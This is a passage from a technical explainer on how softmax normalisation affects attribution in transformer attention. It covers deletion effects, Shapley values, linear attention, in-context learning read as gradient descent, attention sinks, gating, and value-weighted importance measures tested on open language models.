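Because the weights share a divisor, the effect of removing two inputs together is not the sum of their separate effects. Removing stored inputs 1 and 3 leaves only input 2, so the output becomes (0, 2) and the joint deletion effect is (−0.176, −1.155). Their separate effects add up to (−0.933, 0.034), which is nearly zero in the second entry, where most of the actual change occurs.

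Shapley values no longer equal the additive terms either, because under softmax how much an input adds depends on which others are already there. Stored input 1 raises the first entry of the output by 2 when it is added first, but by only 0.705 when it is added last. Softmax over an empty list is undefined, so the table's assumption that a head with no stored inputs returns zero is a choice.

| Stored input | Additive term | Deletion effect | Shapley value |
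|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.489, 0) | (0.705, −0.274) | (1.280, −0.380) |
| 2 | (0, 0.180) | (0.017, 0.114) | (−0.064, 0.814) |
| 3 | (−0.665, 0.665) | (−1.638, 0.307) | (−1.392, 0.411) |

In unnormalised attention, the three columns would be identical. With softmax, only the additive terms and the Shapley values sum to the output. The measures also disagree about which input matters most for the second entry. Stored input 3 has the largest additive term and deletion effect there, but stored input 2 has the largest Shapley value, partly because its value of 2 counts in full in the orders where it joins first.

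### Changing a score slightly

Researchers often use derivatives instead of deletions to measure importance. Raising the score of stored input $j$ a little raises its own weight and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial s_j} = a_j(1 - a_j) \qquad \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = -a_i a_j \quad (i \ne j)$$

Multiplying these by the values and adding them up gives the sensitivity of the output:

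$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j} = a_j v_j - a_j \sum_i a_i v_i = a_j\,(v_j - y)$$

Without softmax, the sensitivity would be the value $v_j$. In the running example, the three sensitivities are (0.532, −0.207), (0.016, 0.104) and (−0.548, 0.103). They cancel, as they must if raising all the scores together changes nothing. (If the head scales its scores, $s_j$ here means the scaled score.)

The deletion effect is the sensitivity divided by $1 - a_j$, so the two always point in the same direction and are nearly equal when the weight $a_j$ is small. The additive term differs from both even when the weight is tiny, because it is $a_j v_j$, while the other two are proportional to $v_j - y$.

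The output's sensitivity to an input's score can be misleading when that input has nearly all the weight. With the scores of 8 and 0 from the earlier scaling example and single-number values of 1 and 0, the first input has a weight of 0.9997. The output's sensitivity to its score is only 0.0003, but deleting the input changes the output from 0.9997 to 0. A method based on these derivatives would therefore rate the input as almost irrelevant, even though it contributes almost all of the output.

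### Softmax attention in feature space

The matrix comes back if one allows it to be infinite. The exponential of a score is a sum of its powers:

$$\exp(k \cdot q) = 1 + (k \cdot q) + \frac{(k \cdot q)^2}{2} + \frac{(k \cdot q)^3}{6} + \cdots$$

Each power of a dot product is a dot product of longer vectors, as with the squared scores discussed earlier. Joining all these vectors end to end gives a feature map $\varphi$ with $\varphi(k) \cdot \varphi(q) = \exp(k \cdot q)$. The feature map needs infinitely many entries because the functions $\exp(k \cdot q)$ of the query $q$ are linearly independent for different keys $k$.

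If the expansion stops after the squared term, a key of two numbers needs six features. In the running example, the exponentials become 5, 2.5 and 8.5 instead of 7.39, 2.72 and 20.09. The weights are then 0.313, 0.156 and 0.531, and the output is (0.094, 0.844). The weights are in the right order, but the first entry of the output has the wrong sign.

Ren and Liu (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens*, write the same exponential in terms of distance:

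$$\exp(k \cdot q) = \exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\|k\|^2\big)\,\exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\|q\|^2\big)\,\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|k - q\|^2\big)$$

The factor that depends on the query's length is the same for every stored input, so it cancels when softmax divides by the sum. Each weight is then proportional to a measure of how close the key is to the query, multiplied by a factor that grows quickly with the key's length. A long key can therefore have a large weight without being the nearest to the query.

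With the full feature map, softmax attention is

$$y = \frac{W\varphi(q)}{z \cdot \varphi(q)} \qquad W = \sum_j v_j \otimes \varphi(k_j) \qquad z = \sum_j \varphi(k_j)$$

The numerator is a linear layer in feature space, equal to unnormalised attention with exponential weights. The denominator is a single number that depends on the query. Contributions add up exactly in the numerator and in the denominator, but not in their ratio. In the running example, the numerator is (−5.31, 25.52) and the denominator is 30.19. Deleting stored input 3 subtracts its part from both, which leaves (14.78, 5.44) and 10.11, and their ratio is again (1.462, 0.538).

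### Normalised linear attention and random features

The original linear transformers keep this fraction but replace the infinite feature map with a short one. Katharopoulos and colleagues used a function that adds 1 to a positive number and takes the exponential of a negative one. It turns the three keys into (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2) and the query into (3, 2). The dot products are 8, 7 and 10, the weights are 0.32, 0.28 and 0.40, and the output is (0.24, 0.96). A matrix with rows (2, 0) and (4, 6) and a vector $z$ = (5, 5) give the same output. Multiplying the matrix by the new query gives (6, 24), which is then divided by 25, the dot product of $z$ and the new query. The memory has a fixed size, as in unnormalised attention, but the weights depend on one another, as in softmax attention.

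The formulas for deletion and joint removal hold here unchanged, because they only require weights that are divided by their sum. A stored input's additive term therefore does not measure the effect of deleting it, even though the layer has a finite matrix. This difference comes from normalisation and does not depend on the exponential.

The feature map has to produce positive numbers. Zhang, Ta and colleagues note that the normalised form is attention-like only if the divisor is nonnegative. Suppose a layer divided the raw scores in the running example by their sum. For the query (1, −2), the scores 1, −2 and −1 sum to −2, so the weights would be −0.5, 1 and 0.5, each with the opposite sign to its score. For the query (1, −1), the scores sum to zero and the output is undefined.

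Many newer linear designs drop the divisor and use decay to keep the matrix from growing too large. Irie and Gershman report that recent work has found normalisation unnecessary in practice for such models. This makes interpretation easier, because in a layer that only adds and decays outer products, deleting a stored input removes exactly that input's additive term.

Other designs approximate softmax with random features. In the version that Ren and Liu describe, one draws a vector $w$ of independent standard normal numbers and computes the feature $\exp(w \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2)$ for each key or query $x$. The product of a key's feature and a query's feature equals $\exp(k \cdot q)$ on average, so the mean over many random vectors approaches the exact exponential. But the variance of a single product, relative to the square of the exact value, is $\exp(\|k+q\|^2) - 1$. For the third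 key and the query (2, 1), this is about 442,000, so reducing the typical error to 10% by plain sampling would take about 44 million features, though shorter vectors need far fewer. Irie and Gershman write that these approximations, which become exact only with infinitely many features, do not perform well in practice.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

Large language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, called demonstrations, without any change to their parameters, which is known as in-context learning. A linear layer trained by gradient descent is unnormalised attention over its training examples, and some researchers have applied this identity in reverse to describe attention over demonstrations as a form of training.

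Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, start with a softmax head that attends to the demonstrations and to the rest of the prompt. They then remove the softmax and the scaling "for ease of qualitative analysis". What is left splits into two matrices:

$$y \approx \Big(W_{\text{ZSL}} + \sum_i (W_V x_i') \otimes (W_K x_i')\Big)\,q$$

Here $x_i'$ are the demonstration tokens, and $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ is the matrix built from the rest of the prompt. The sum has the same form as a gradient descent update, with keys in place of training inputs and values in place of error signals. Dai and colleagues call the values "meta-gradients" and describe in-context learning as an implicit form of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

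The step that removes the softmax is a poor approximation even when the scores are close to zero. All the weights are then close to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of stored inputs, and the sensitivity formula gives

$$y \approx \bar v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j\,(v_j - \bar v)$$

where $\bar v$ is the average value. For the query (0.2, 0.1) in the running example, softmax attention returns (0.297, 0.968) and this formula returns (0.300, 0.967), but unnormalised attention returns (0.1, 0.5). The correct linear approximation adds the average value and measures every other value relative to it, and dropping the softmax does neither.

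The analogy with training is also weaker than the matching formulas suggest. In gradient descent, the error signal shrinks as the layer gets better at an example, but a demonstration's value stays the same whatever the matrix already returns for its key. One can still write the update as an exact gradient step on the loss $-\sum_j v_j \cdot W k_j$, as Zhang, Ta and colleagues do for linear attention. But this loss is linear in $W$, so it has no minimum and its gradient is the same everywhere. Any fixed change to a matrix is a gradient step on some linear loss.

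Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show the missing part in *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation is Meta-Optimizer on Output Projection Layer*. They studied a translation system that looks up similar stored passages as it translates, and they also dropped the softmax to read the lookup as gradient descent. In their comparison, the lookup pairs each key with a vector that marks the correct word. Fine-tuning the output layer pairs the same key with that vector minus the probabilities the model already assigned, so only the fine-tuning update vanishes once the model is right. The system's predictions were still closer to those of the fine-tuned output layer than to those of the original model.

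Dai and colleagues tested their account on six classification datasets, using two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They gave each model up to 32 demonstrations, either in the prompt or as training data for one pass of fine-tuning that changed only the key and value projections.

| Average over six datasets | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that in-context learning also made | 85.6% | 89.4% |
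| Cosine between the two changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 |
| Same cosine for a random change | 0.002 | −0.001 |
| Similarity of attention weights to those before fine-tuning | 0.338 | 0.355 |
| Similarity of attention weights to those after fine-tuning | 0.442 | 0.434 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks. The smaller model classified about 75% of all examples correctly with demonstrations in its prompt, so an unrelated method with the same accuracy would also have made many of the same corrections. The cosines are well above chance, but a cosine of 0.186 means an angle of about 79 degrees, so most of the change that in-context learning makes is not in the direction of fine-tuning. The accuracies also differ a great deal. On SST2, a set of film reviews, the smaller model scored 70.5% without demonstrations, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with in-context learning.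 If fine-tuning and in-context learning were the same process, their scores should have been close.

In a more literal version of the claim, the values hold the errors. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues chose the matrices of a layer without softmax by hand. Each token holds an input $x_i$ and its correct answer $y_i$. The key and query projections pick out the input, and the value projection computes $W_0 x_i - y_i$, the error of a reference linear model $W_0$. One pass through the layer then equals one gradient step on that model's squared error, using all the examples at once. The two training examples used earlier were input (1, 0) with target 2 and input (1, 1) with target 2. Starting from zero with a step size of 0.5 per example, this step produces the matrix (2, 1), whereas training on the examples one after the other gave (1.5,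 0.5).

Training can also lead to such solutions. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a result by Ahn and colleagues that, in their setting, the optimal transformer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, a variant that rescales the gradient, and each further layer can take another. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports that with a causal mask the same construction amounts to online gradient descent with a step size that never shrinks, which need not converge to the best solution. The survey adds that this line of work mostly considers linear attention. This focus is still common. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026), for example, defines both softmax and linear attention and says that linear attention allows a cleaner analysis.

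Ren and Liu put the softmax back with the help of the feature map. They define a "dual model", $f(x) = W\varphi(x)$, and prove that one gradient step on it reproduces the output of a softmax head. The loss for that step is

$$-\frac{1}{\eta D}\sum_i v_i \cdot W\varphi(k_i)$$

where the sum runs over the demonstration tokens and $\eta$ is the learning rate. They call $D$ a constant, but it is the softmax divisor and so depends on the query. In the running example it is 30.19 for the query (2, 1) and 6.44 for the query (1, 0). The starting matrix contains the same divisor. The theorem is therefore correct for each query separately, but each query has its own starting matrix and its own training run, whereas ordinary training produces one matrix for all test inputs.

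Ren and Liu trained one attention layer on linear regression problems with inputs of 11 numbers. They replaced exact softmax with 1,200 random features to build the dual model. After the dual model was trained on 15 demonstration tokens, its prediction matched the layer's output exactly. The layer and the dual model used the same features, so the match confirms the algebra but is not evidence about exact softmax or language models. Ren and Liu also note that they compare attention with training the dual model, not with fine-tuning the original transformer.

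*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) more explicitly treats the divisor as a learning rate that adapts to the context. On its synthetic classification task, softmax attention outperformed linear attention, which required both the shape of the kernel and the adaptive learning rate. If the loss weights each demonstration equally, deleting one removes its update and raises the learning rate for all the others.

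The main objection to this approach is that it shows what transformers can do, not what trained language models do. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate these claims and note that the hand-built key and query matrices would need more than 99.99% of their entries to be zero in a model with the dimensions of LLaMa-7B, while the real matrices are far less sparse. The construction also divides by the number of demonstrations, which a fixed matrix can't adjust to. Softmax would supply that division when the scores are nearly equal, but the construction has no softmax. In the language model GPT-J, the ability to learn from demonstrations stayed about the same over a stretch of training in which the parameters kept changing, so it doesn't seem to depend on one special setting of the matrices.

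Shen and colleagues also point out that a gradient step on the average loss gives the same result for any order of the demonstrations, while language models are sensitive to order. They confirmed the difference on LLaMa-7B with ten orderings of eight demonstrations. This rules out an equivalence with full-batch gradient descent for the whole model, though not with methods that take one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning did. The difference is also little evidence about softmax, because a single head without position information returns the same output for any order of the stored inputs, with or without normalisation. The sensitivity to order comes from position encodings and from the causal mask, which lets later demonstrations draw on earlier ones as they pass through the layers.

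*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the original tests. According to Ren and Liu, Deutch and colleagues found shortcomings in the similarity measures and proposed a variant of gradient descent that imitates in-context learning better. This variant updates each layer without using information from the layers above it, a restriction that also applies to a model reading its prompt. Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on LLaMa-7B and found that the two change the model's output probabilities in different ways, and that the gap varies with the dataset and the number of demonstrations. They regard the equivalence of in-context learning and gradient descent as an open hypothesis for pretrained models.

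## Why softmax attention puts large weights on uninformative tokens

In most language models, the first token of a text receives far more attention than its meaning justifies. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that, in all but the two lowest layers, the last token of a 4,096-token text often puts more than half of its attention on the first. The first token is the most common attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, counts a token as a sink only if it receives a large weight but contributes little.

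Heads put large weights on the first token almost regardless of the text's content. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads whose average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads met this threshold on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. The first token's value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key vectors were also short, but they pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries, which gave them high scores.

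### A way to output almost nothing

A softmax head always returns a weighted average of its values, so its output is near zero only if the values cancel or if a token with a value near zero takes most of the weight. The first token is well suited to taking this weight because every later token can attend to it.

If the running example gains a first token with key (3, 0) and value (0, 0), that token's score for the query (2, 1) is 6 and its weight is 0.930. The other three weights shrink to 0.017, 0.006 and 0.046, and the output shrinks from (−0.176, 0.845) to (−0.012, 0.059). Because the sink's value is zero, its additive term and signed share are also zero, but deleting it restores the old output, which is more than 14 times as long. The *Streaming* paper gives the same explanation for why language models break down when the first tokens are dropped from memory. Dropping those tokens removes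 a large part of the softmax divisor.

### A task that forces a sink

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that a softmax model needs a sink for one simple task. Each sequence has a start token, one trigger token and ordinary tokens. Three entries of each token's vector mark its type, and the rest hold random content, except in the start token, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger. At every other position it must output zero. For the sequence start, A, B, trigger, C, the correct outputs are 0, 0, 0, the average of A, B and the trigger, and 0.

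The first theorem concerns a single softmax layer with one head. For any sink weight and probability below 1, if the layer's worst-case error is small enough, then with at least that probability the start token receives at least that weight at every non-trigger position.

The proof rests on the fact that a token's value is the same for every query. The argument goes as follows, with the output projection counted as part of the value:

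1. At the first position the head sees only the start token, which therefore has a weight of 1. The correct output is zero, so the start token's value must be close to zero.
2. If an ordinary token A comes next, the output is A's weight times A's value, plus almost nothing. This must also be close to zero, so either the weight or the value is tiny.
3. Further tokens only enlarge the softmax divisor, so they can't increase A's weight. A's additive term therefore stays close to zero at every later non-trigger position as well.
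4. Now suppose the start token doesn't take nearly all the weight. Some ordinary tokens then keep a substantial weight, and their values must be close to zero. But when such a token comes before a trigger, the head has to include its content in the average, and it can't do that with a value of almost zero.

A's key still affects the trigger's weight, which scales the trigger's value, so the output could carry some information about A. But this scaling changes the output along only one direction, and the content has at least two independent entries, so the head can't reproduce all of it.

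According to Ran-Milo, the argument extends to any weights whose sum stays above some positive constant and none of which increases when another key is added. Normalised linear attention with positive features meets both conditions, so it also needs a sink, even though it has a finite matrix.

For several layers, the theorem shows only that, with high probability, at least one layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. If every layer leaves the second token at least a fraction ε of its own weight, then $D$ layers together leave it at least $\varepsilon^D$, and the earlier argument applies. A single layer with a sink is enough to make the product of these fractions small, so the theorem doesn't determine which layer has it.

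### The same task without a sink

Ran-Milo also gives an exact solution with ReLU attention, which is unnormalised. The query is built only from the entry that marks the trigger, so at every other position it is the zero vector, which makes all the weights and the output zero. At the trigger, the query scores 0 with the start token and 1 with every other token. Dividing by the number of these other tokens gives the average.

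All the scores in this construction are 0 or 1, so the ReLU never changes them. Unnormalised attention with the same matrices and division solves the task just as well. The division doesn't reintroduce the sink, because it depends only on the token's position and leaves zero weights at zero.

Ran-Milo trained small models on sequences of 16 tokens until every output entry was within 0.01 of its target. A single softmax head put almost all its weight on the start token at every non-trigger position, with hardly any variation across 1,000 test sequences. The ReLU version reached similar accuracy with weights near zero at those positions. With two layers of two heads, every softmax head had a sink. With four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer had none while others did, which is consistent with the multi-layer theorem. ReLU models of both sizes had no sinks.

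These results confirm the theorem for models that solve this task, but they don't show whether language models contain heads that work the same way. Ran-Milo points to an "apostrophe head" in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*). A head in Llama 2-7B is similarly active on code and dormant on encyclopedia text. Two examples don't show that most sinks arise this way. The theorem also covers only stacks of attention layers, without the feed-forward blocks of a real transformer, and it doesn't specify how small the error must be. A head in a language model may not need to output exactly zero, since later components can cancel a constant.

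### Removing normalisation from language models

Gu and colleagues had already tested the role of normalisation on real text. They trained models with about 60 million parameters, not counting word embeddings, and varied only how the attention weights were computed. Some models used the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1.

| Weight before any division | Divided by the sum | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
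|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of the score (softmax) | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid of the score | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid of the score | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Dot product after a positive feature map | Yes | 53.65% | 4.19 |
| Plain dot product | No | 0.00% | 3.99 |

The two sigmoid rows are the most informative because they differ only in the division. The fourth row, the linear attention of Katharopoulos and colleagues, had the most sinks. Plain dot products, the scaled version of unnormalised attention, produced no sinks, but the model predicted text noticeably worse than with softmax.

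In models with a billion parameters, 45.11% of heads had a sink with softmax attention and 2.46% with unnormalised sigmoid attention. The loss was slightly higher with sigmoid, at 3.10 compared with 3.07. The sigmoid weights don't sum to one, so to compare them with softmax weights, Gu and colleagues divided them by their sum, but only for the measurement. The low sigmoid figure means that the first token rarely took a large share of a head's total weight, whatever that total was.

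Another experiment kept softmax but gave every head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. With this change, 73.34% of heads had a sink on the extra key, none had one on the first token, and the loss was almost unchanged at 3.72. When the researchers instead fixed the extra value at a vector of length 20, the sinks largely returned to the first token. This is good evidence that heads use sinks because the sinks' values are small, and it comes from language modelling rather than a task designed to require sinks.

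### Why the first token

Normalisation explains why a head needs a sink, but not how the first token becomes that sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its head output is a single value vector. Later tokens average several value vectors, and averages vary less. In Llama-2-7B, the first token's head outputs in an early layer vary much more from text to text than those of later tokens.

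The feed-forward block then amplifies the difference. A few of its units, which Li and colleagues call super neurons, have unusually large weights and respond strongly to the first token. Their output goes into a few entries of the token's vector. After the next normalisation step, one entry is more than 260 times the average size, so the vector points in almost the same direction whatever the token is. The token's key is therefore nearly constant, and many heads produce queries that match it.

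Li and colleagues turned the eleventh token into a sink by preventing it from attending to any earlier token. Amplifying how far its head outputs deviated from their mean had the same effect, but simply making the outputs longer did not. The account also fits a finding by Gu and colleagues that sinks disappear from LLaMA models when a text consists of one token repeated. Averaging identical values doesn't reduce their variation, so every position resembles the first in this respect.

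Li and colleagues describe their account as complementary to the idea that sinks let a head do nothing, and the evidence mostly supports this. Their interventions show how a head in a trained model comes to attend to its sink. Because the model's heads already attended to tokens with this signature, the interventions don't explain why training produced such heads.

One of their results seems to conflict with the normalisation account. They trained models with 152 million parameters that kept softmax but rescaled each head's output to a standard size. This suppressed the sinks and lowered the validation loss from 2.781 to 2.742, averaged over four runs. But the rescaling also removes the benefit of a sink, because a head can no longer output almost nothing. If a head puts 93% of its weight on a zero value, its output shrinks to 7% of its former length, and the rescaling restores it. Ran-Milo's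 theorem doesn't apply to such a layer, since it assumes that nothing rescales the weighted sum. The lower loss does suggest that small language models can do without heads that output almost nothing.

The training objective also matters. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained the same softmax model to look up a value in a text, with and without also training it to predict every next token. The first token received 31.6% of the attention on average with next-token prediction and 4.9% without it. The causal mask was the same in both cases, so the variance difference cannot be the whole explanation. But these models had only about a million parameters, and the first token's share ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across three runs with the full objective.

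### A learned term in the softmax divisor

If heads need somewhere to put unused weight, a designer can provide it directly. Miller proposed in 2023 to add 1 to the softmax divisor, as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) recounts. OpenAI's gpt-oss models replace the 1 with a learned term $e^b$, which has a separate $b$ for each head:

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{e^b + Z} \qquad Z = \sum_m \exp(s_m)$$

The head behaves exactly as if it had one more stored input, with a score of $b$ for every query and a value of zero. Gu and colleagues' extra key is nearly the same, except that its score still depends on the query. With $b = 6$, the running example gives the same small weights and the same output as with the sink token.

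*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that these weights are the ordinary softmax weights multiplied by a single factor:

$$\frac{Z}{e^b + Z} = \sigma(\log Z - b)$$

The factor is the same for all stored inputs, so their ranking doesn't change. *Affine-Scaled Attention* objects that the learned term $b$ gives limited control because it is the same for every input, but the factor still depends on the input through $Z$. Scores of 2, 1 and 3 give a factor of 0.07. Adding 10 to each score raises the factor to 0.999, and subtracting 10 lowers it to about 0.000003. Unlike a head with ordinary softmax, a head with the extra term therefore produces a large output only if some key matches the query well.

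The weights on real tokens now sum to less than one, and the shortfall shows how inactive the head is. Recomputing the weights from the scores with ordinary softmax would lose this information and, in the first case, make every weight 14 times too large. Leaving the sink out of a heatmap and rescaling the other weights to sum to one has the same effect in an ordinary model.

The extra learned term $e^b$ also brings additive terms closer to deletion effects. When $e^b$ is much larger than $Z$, removing one token barely changes the divisor, so each weight depends almost entirely on its own key. For stored input 3 with $b = 6$, the additive term is (−0.046, 0.046) and the deletion effect is (−0.048, 0.046), compared with (−0.665, 0.665) and (−1.638, 0.307) under ordinary softmax. A sink token with a value near zero has the same effect on the other tokens. When $e^b$ takes little of the weight,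 the head behaves like ordinary softmax.

### A gate on the head's output

Another remedy leaves the softmax weights alone and multiplies the head's output by a gate. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses one number per head, computed from the current token's vector $x_t$:

$$y = \sigma(w \cdot x_t)\; W_O \sum_j a_j v_j$$

where $w$ is a learned vector. A gate near zero silences the head even if a key matches the query well, which a term in the divisor can't do.

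*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares many kinds of gate in 15-billion-parameter models trained on 400 billion tokens. The most effective gate has a separate number for each entry of the head's output. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Gate on the head's output | Average weight on first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
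| None | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| One number per entry | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Per entry, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| Per entry, same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Per entry, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

The last row is the best test of why sinks form, because its gate can't fall below 0.5 and so can't bring a head's output close to zero. With that gate, the sinks remained almost as strong as with no gate. The most effective gate had an average value of 0.116, so it suppressed most of the output most of the time.

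The gains in quality have less to do with sinks. The gate shared by all heads left much of the sink in place but achieved nearly the same perplexity as the best gates. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the nonlinear step that a gate adds between the value and output projections. On RULER, a test of long-text abilities, a gated model scored 79.8 and an ungated one 79.5 at 32,000 tokens, the length they had been trained for. After both were extended to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. The researchers suspect that sinks adapt poorly to the changed position encoding, but they have no rigorous explanation.

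Rizwan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect in their tiny models. The first token's share of attention fell from 31.6% to 26.1%, a drop well within the variation between runs. Their gates averaged 0.686 after 1,500 training steps, so they had not learned to close.

With a gate, the weights in a heatmap still sum to one, but they no longer measure how much the head adds to the output. If the projected values are equally long, a token with a weight of 0.9 in a head with a gate of 0.01 contributes less than a token with a weight of 0.1 in a head with a gate of 0.5. If the gate is one number per head, multiplying the weights by it corrects this. A gate with one number per entry also changes the direction of the values, so it has to be applied to each value before computing the additive term. With either gate, removing a token still changes the other weights, so the problem of deletion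 remains.

### Released models

Several recent models use one of these remedies. Like gpt-oss, MiMo-V2-Flash has a learned term in each head's divisor. Many of its layers attend only to a short window of recent tokens, so later tokens in a long text can't use the first token as a sink in those layers. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) states that the learned term greatly improves models with such layers, which then match or beat models whose layers all attend to the full text.

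Kimi K3 uses gated softmax attention in 24 of its 93 layers and linear attention with a fixed-size memory in the other 69, according to Rizwan and colleagues. Its developers have published benchmark scores for contexts of up to a million tokens but no measurements of sinks. The best evidence that gates remove sinks in large models therefore still comes from Qiu and colleagues' training runs, which also produced released models.

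## Testing weights against measures that include the values

Experiments on trained transformers can show how much attention weights differ from measures that include the values, and which better predict the effect of removing a token. Kobayashi and colleagues made an early comparison in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). They multiplied each weight by the length of the value after the head's output projection, which gives the length of the additive term. In BERT, many heads put large weights on the markers that open and separate passages, but the projected values of these markers were short, so their additive terms were small. In a translation transformer, the lengths of the additive terms matched source words to target words better than the weights did.

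Length leaves out direction, which the signed share includes. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether direction matters in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B.

### Removing the tokens that each measure ranks highest

They compared four measures, each of which adds something to the one before:

1. the attention weight
2. the weight times the length of the projected value
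3. that product divided by the length of the layer's output
4. the absolute value of the token's signed share in the layer's output, which adds the alignment between value and output

They scored each token in each head by averaging each measure over the token's own position and all later ones. They then removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring tokens by setting their projected values to zero in every layer. If a measure is good, removing the highest-scoring tokens should raise perplexity sharply, and removing the lowest-scoring ones should hardly affect it. The texts had up to 512 tokens and came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

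Signed shares did best, followed by the third measure, the second and finally the plain weight. This order held in all four models on both datasets, with few exceptions. Adding alignment improved results the most, while dividing by the length of the output helped little. At any one position, the divisor is the same for every token and head in a layer, so it only changes how much each position counts in the average. In Llama-3.1-8B, ranking by signed share also let the researchers remove more low-ranked tokens before accuracy fell on question-answering tests such as MMLU and BoolQ. They present these results as curves, without figures for the size of the gaps. When they ranked tokens across all layers at once instead of within each layer, the advantage shrank, and the results for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B became erratic.

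The experiment ranks tokens by the absolute value of their shares, so a token with a share of −0.2 ranks as high as one with a share of 0.2. This makes sense for a removal test, since removing either token changes the output. But the results can't show whether tokens with negative shares make the model's prediction less likely.

The experiment also sets values to zero instead of deleting tokens, so it removes only a token's additive term and leaves the other weights unchanged. The removal test therefore favours measures computed from additive terms, such as the second, third and fourth. It is still informative because perplexity depends on everything the later layers do with the altered output, and none of the measures uses that information.

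The main experiment did not remove attention sinks. The researchers protected every token whose vector had a cosine above 0.95 with that of the marker at the start of the text, because they held that sinks carry no meaning and that removing them would distort the comparison. When they allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the highest weights broke the models at once, while removing those with the highest signed shares damaged them gradually. They conclude that attention weights wrongly rank sinks as important. But when they remove other tokens, they treat greater damage as a sign of a better measure. By that standard, the weights correctly identified the tokens the models needed most. Qwen3-8B has several sinks, and most of the measures ranked some of them low, so removing its low-ranked tokens damaged the model early. Signed shares are better than weights at finding the tokens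 whose content matters, but they can underrate tokens that the model needs for other reasons.

### How much of a share the weight explains

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested how much each factor of the signed share (weight, relative length and alignment) matters in Llama-3.1-8B. They predicted the shares from one factor, or from the product of two, multiplied by a fitted constant. For each fit, they sampled 5 million shares from FineWeb-Edu texts. The table gives the percentage of the variance in the shares that each prediction explains.

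| Predictor | All tokens | First token | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5.5% | 7.9% | 44.9% |
| Relative length | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Alignment | 3.6% | 51.8% | 2.8% |
| Weight × relative length | 48.9% | 15.7% | 57.9% |
| Weight × alignment | 30.5% | 61.1% | 83.4% |
| Relative length × alignment | 2.0% | 72.5% | 2.1% |

The results on GSM8K were within four percentage points of these. All three factors together would explain 100% by definition, so a high figure for two of them shows only how much an interpreter loses by leaving out the third. For tokens other than the first, leaving out length lowers the figure by about 17 percentage points and leaving out alignment lowers it by 42. For all tokens together, leaving out length lowers it more than leaving out alignment does, because the first token's value is usually very short and its weight very large. The paper's claim that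 direction matters more than length is therefore true within each group of tokens but not across them.

The 5.5% figure is so low partly because a single constant has to fit both the first token, which acts as a sink, and the ordinary tokens. On average, the first token received 70.8% of the attention weight but had only a 14.2% share of the layer's output. When the first token is excluded, the weight explains 44.9% of the variance among the other tokens.

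The first token also distorts how selective a head appears. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured selectivity with entropy, which converts to an equivalent number of equally weighted tokens. In a typical head of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention weights are as concentrated as if they were spread equally over 3.4 tokens, and the absolute shares as if over 6.0. Without the first token, the figures are 13.6 for the weights and 9.7 for the shares. A heatmap of attention weights therefore makes heads look more selective than they are if it includes the first token, and less selective if it omits it.

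### What the values of sinks do

Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the values of sinks, although short, have a consistent direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's projected value has a cosine of about −0.2 with the values of later tokens, while the later tokens' values have a cosine of about 0.2 with one another.

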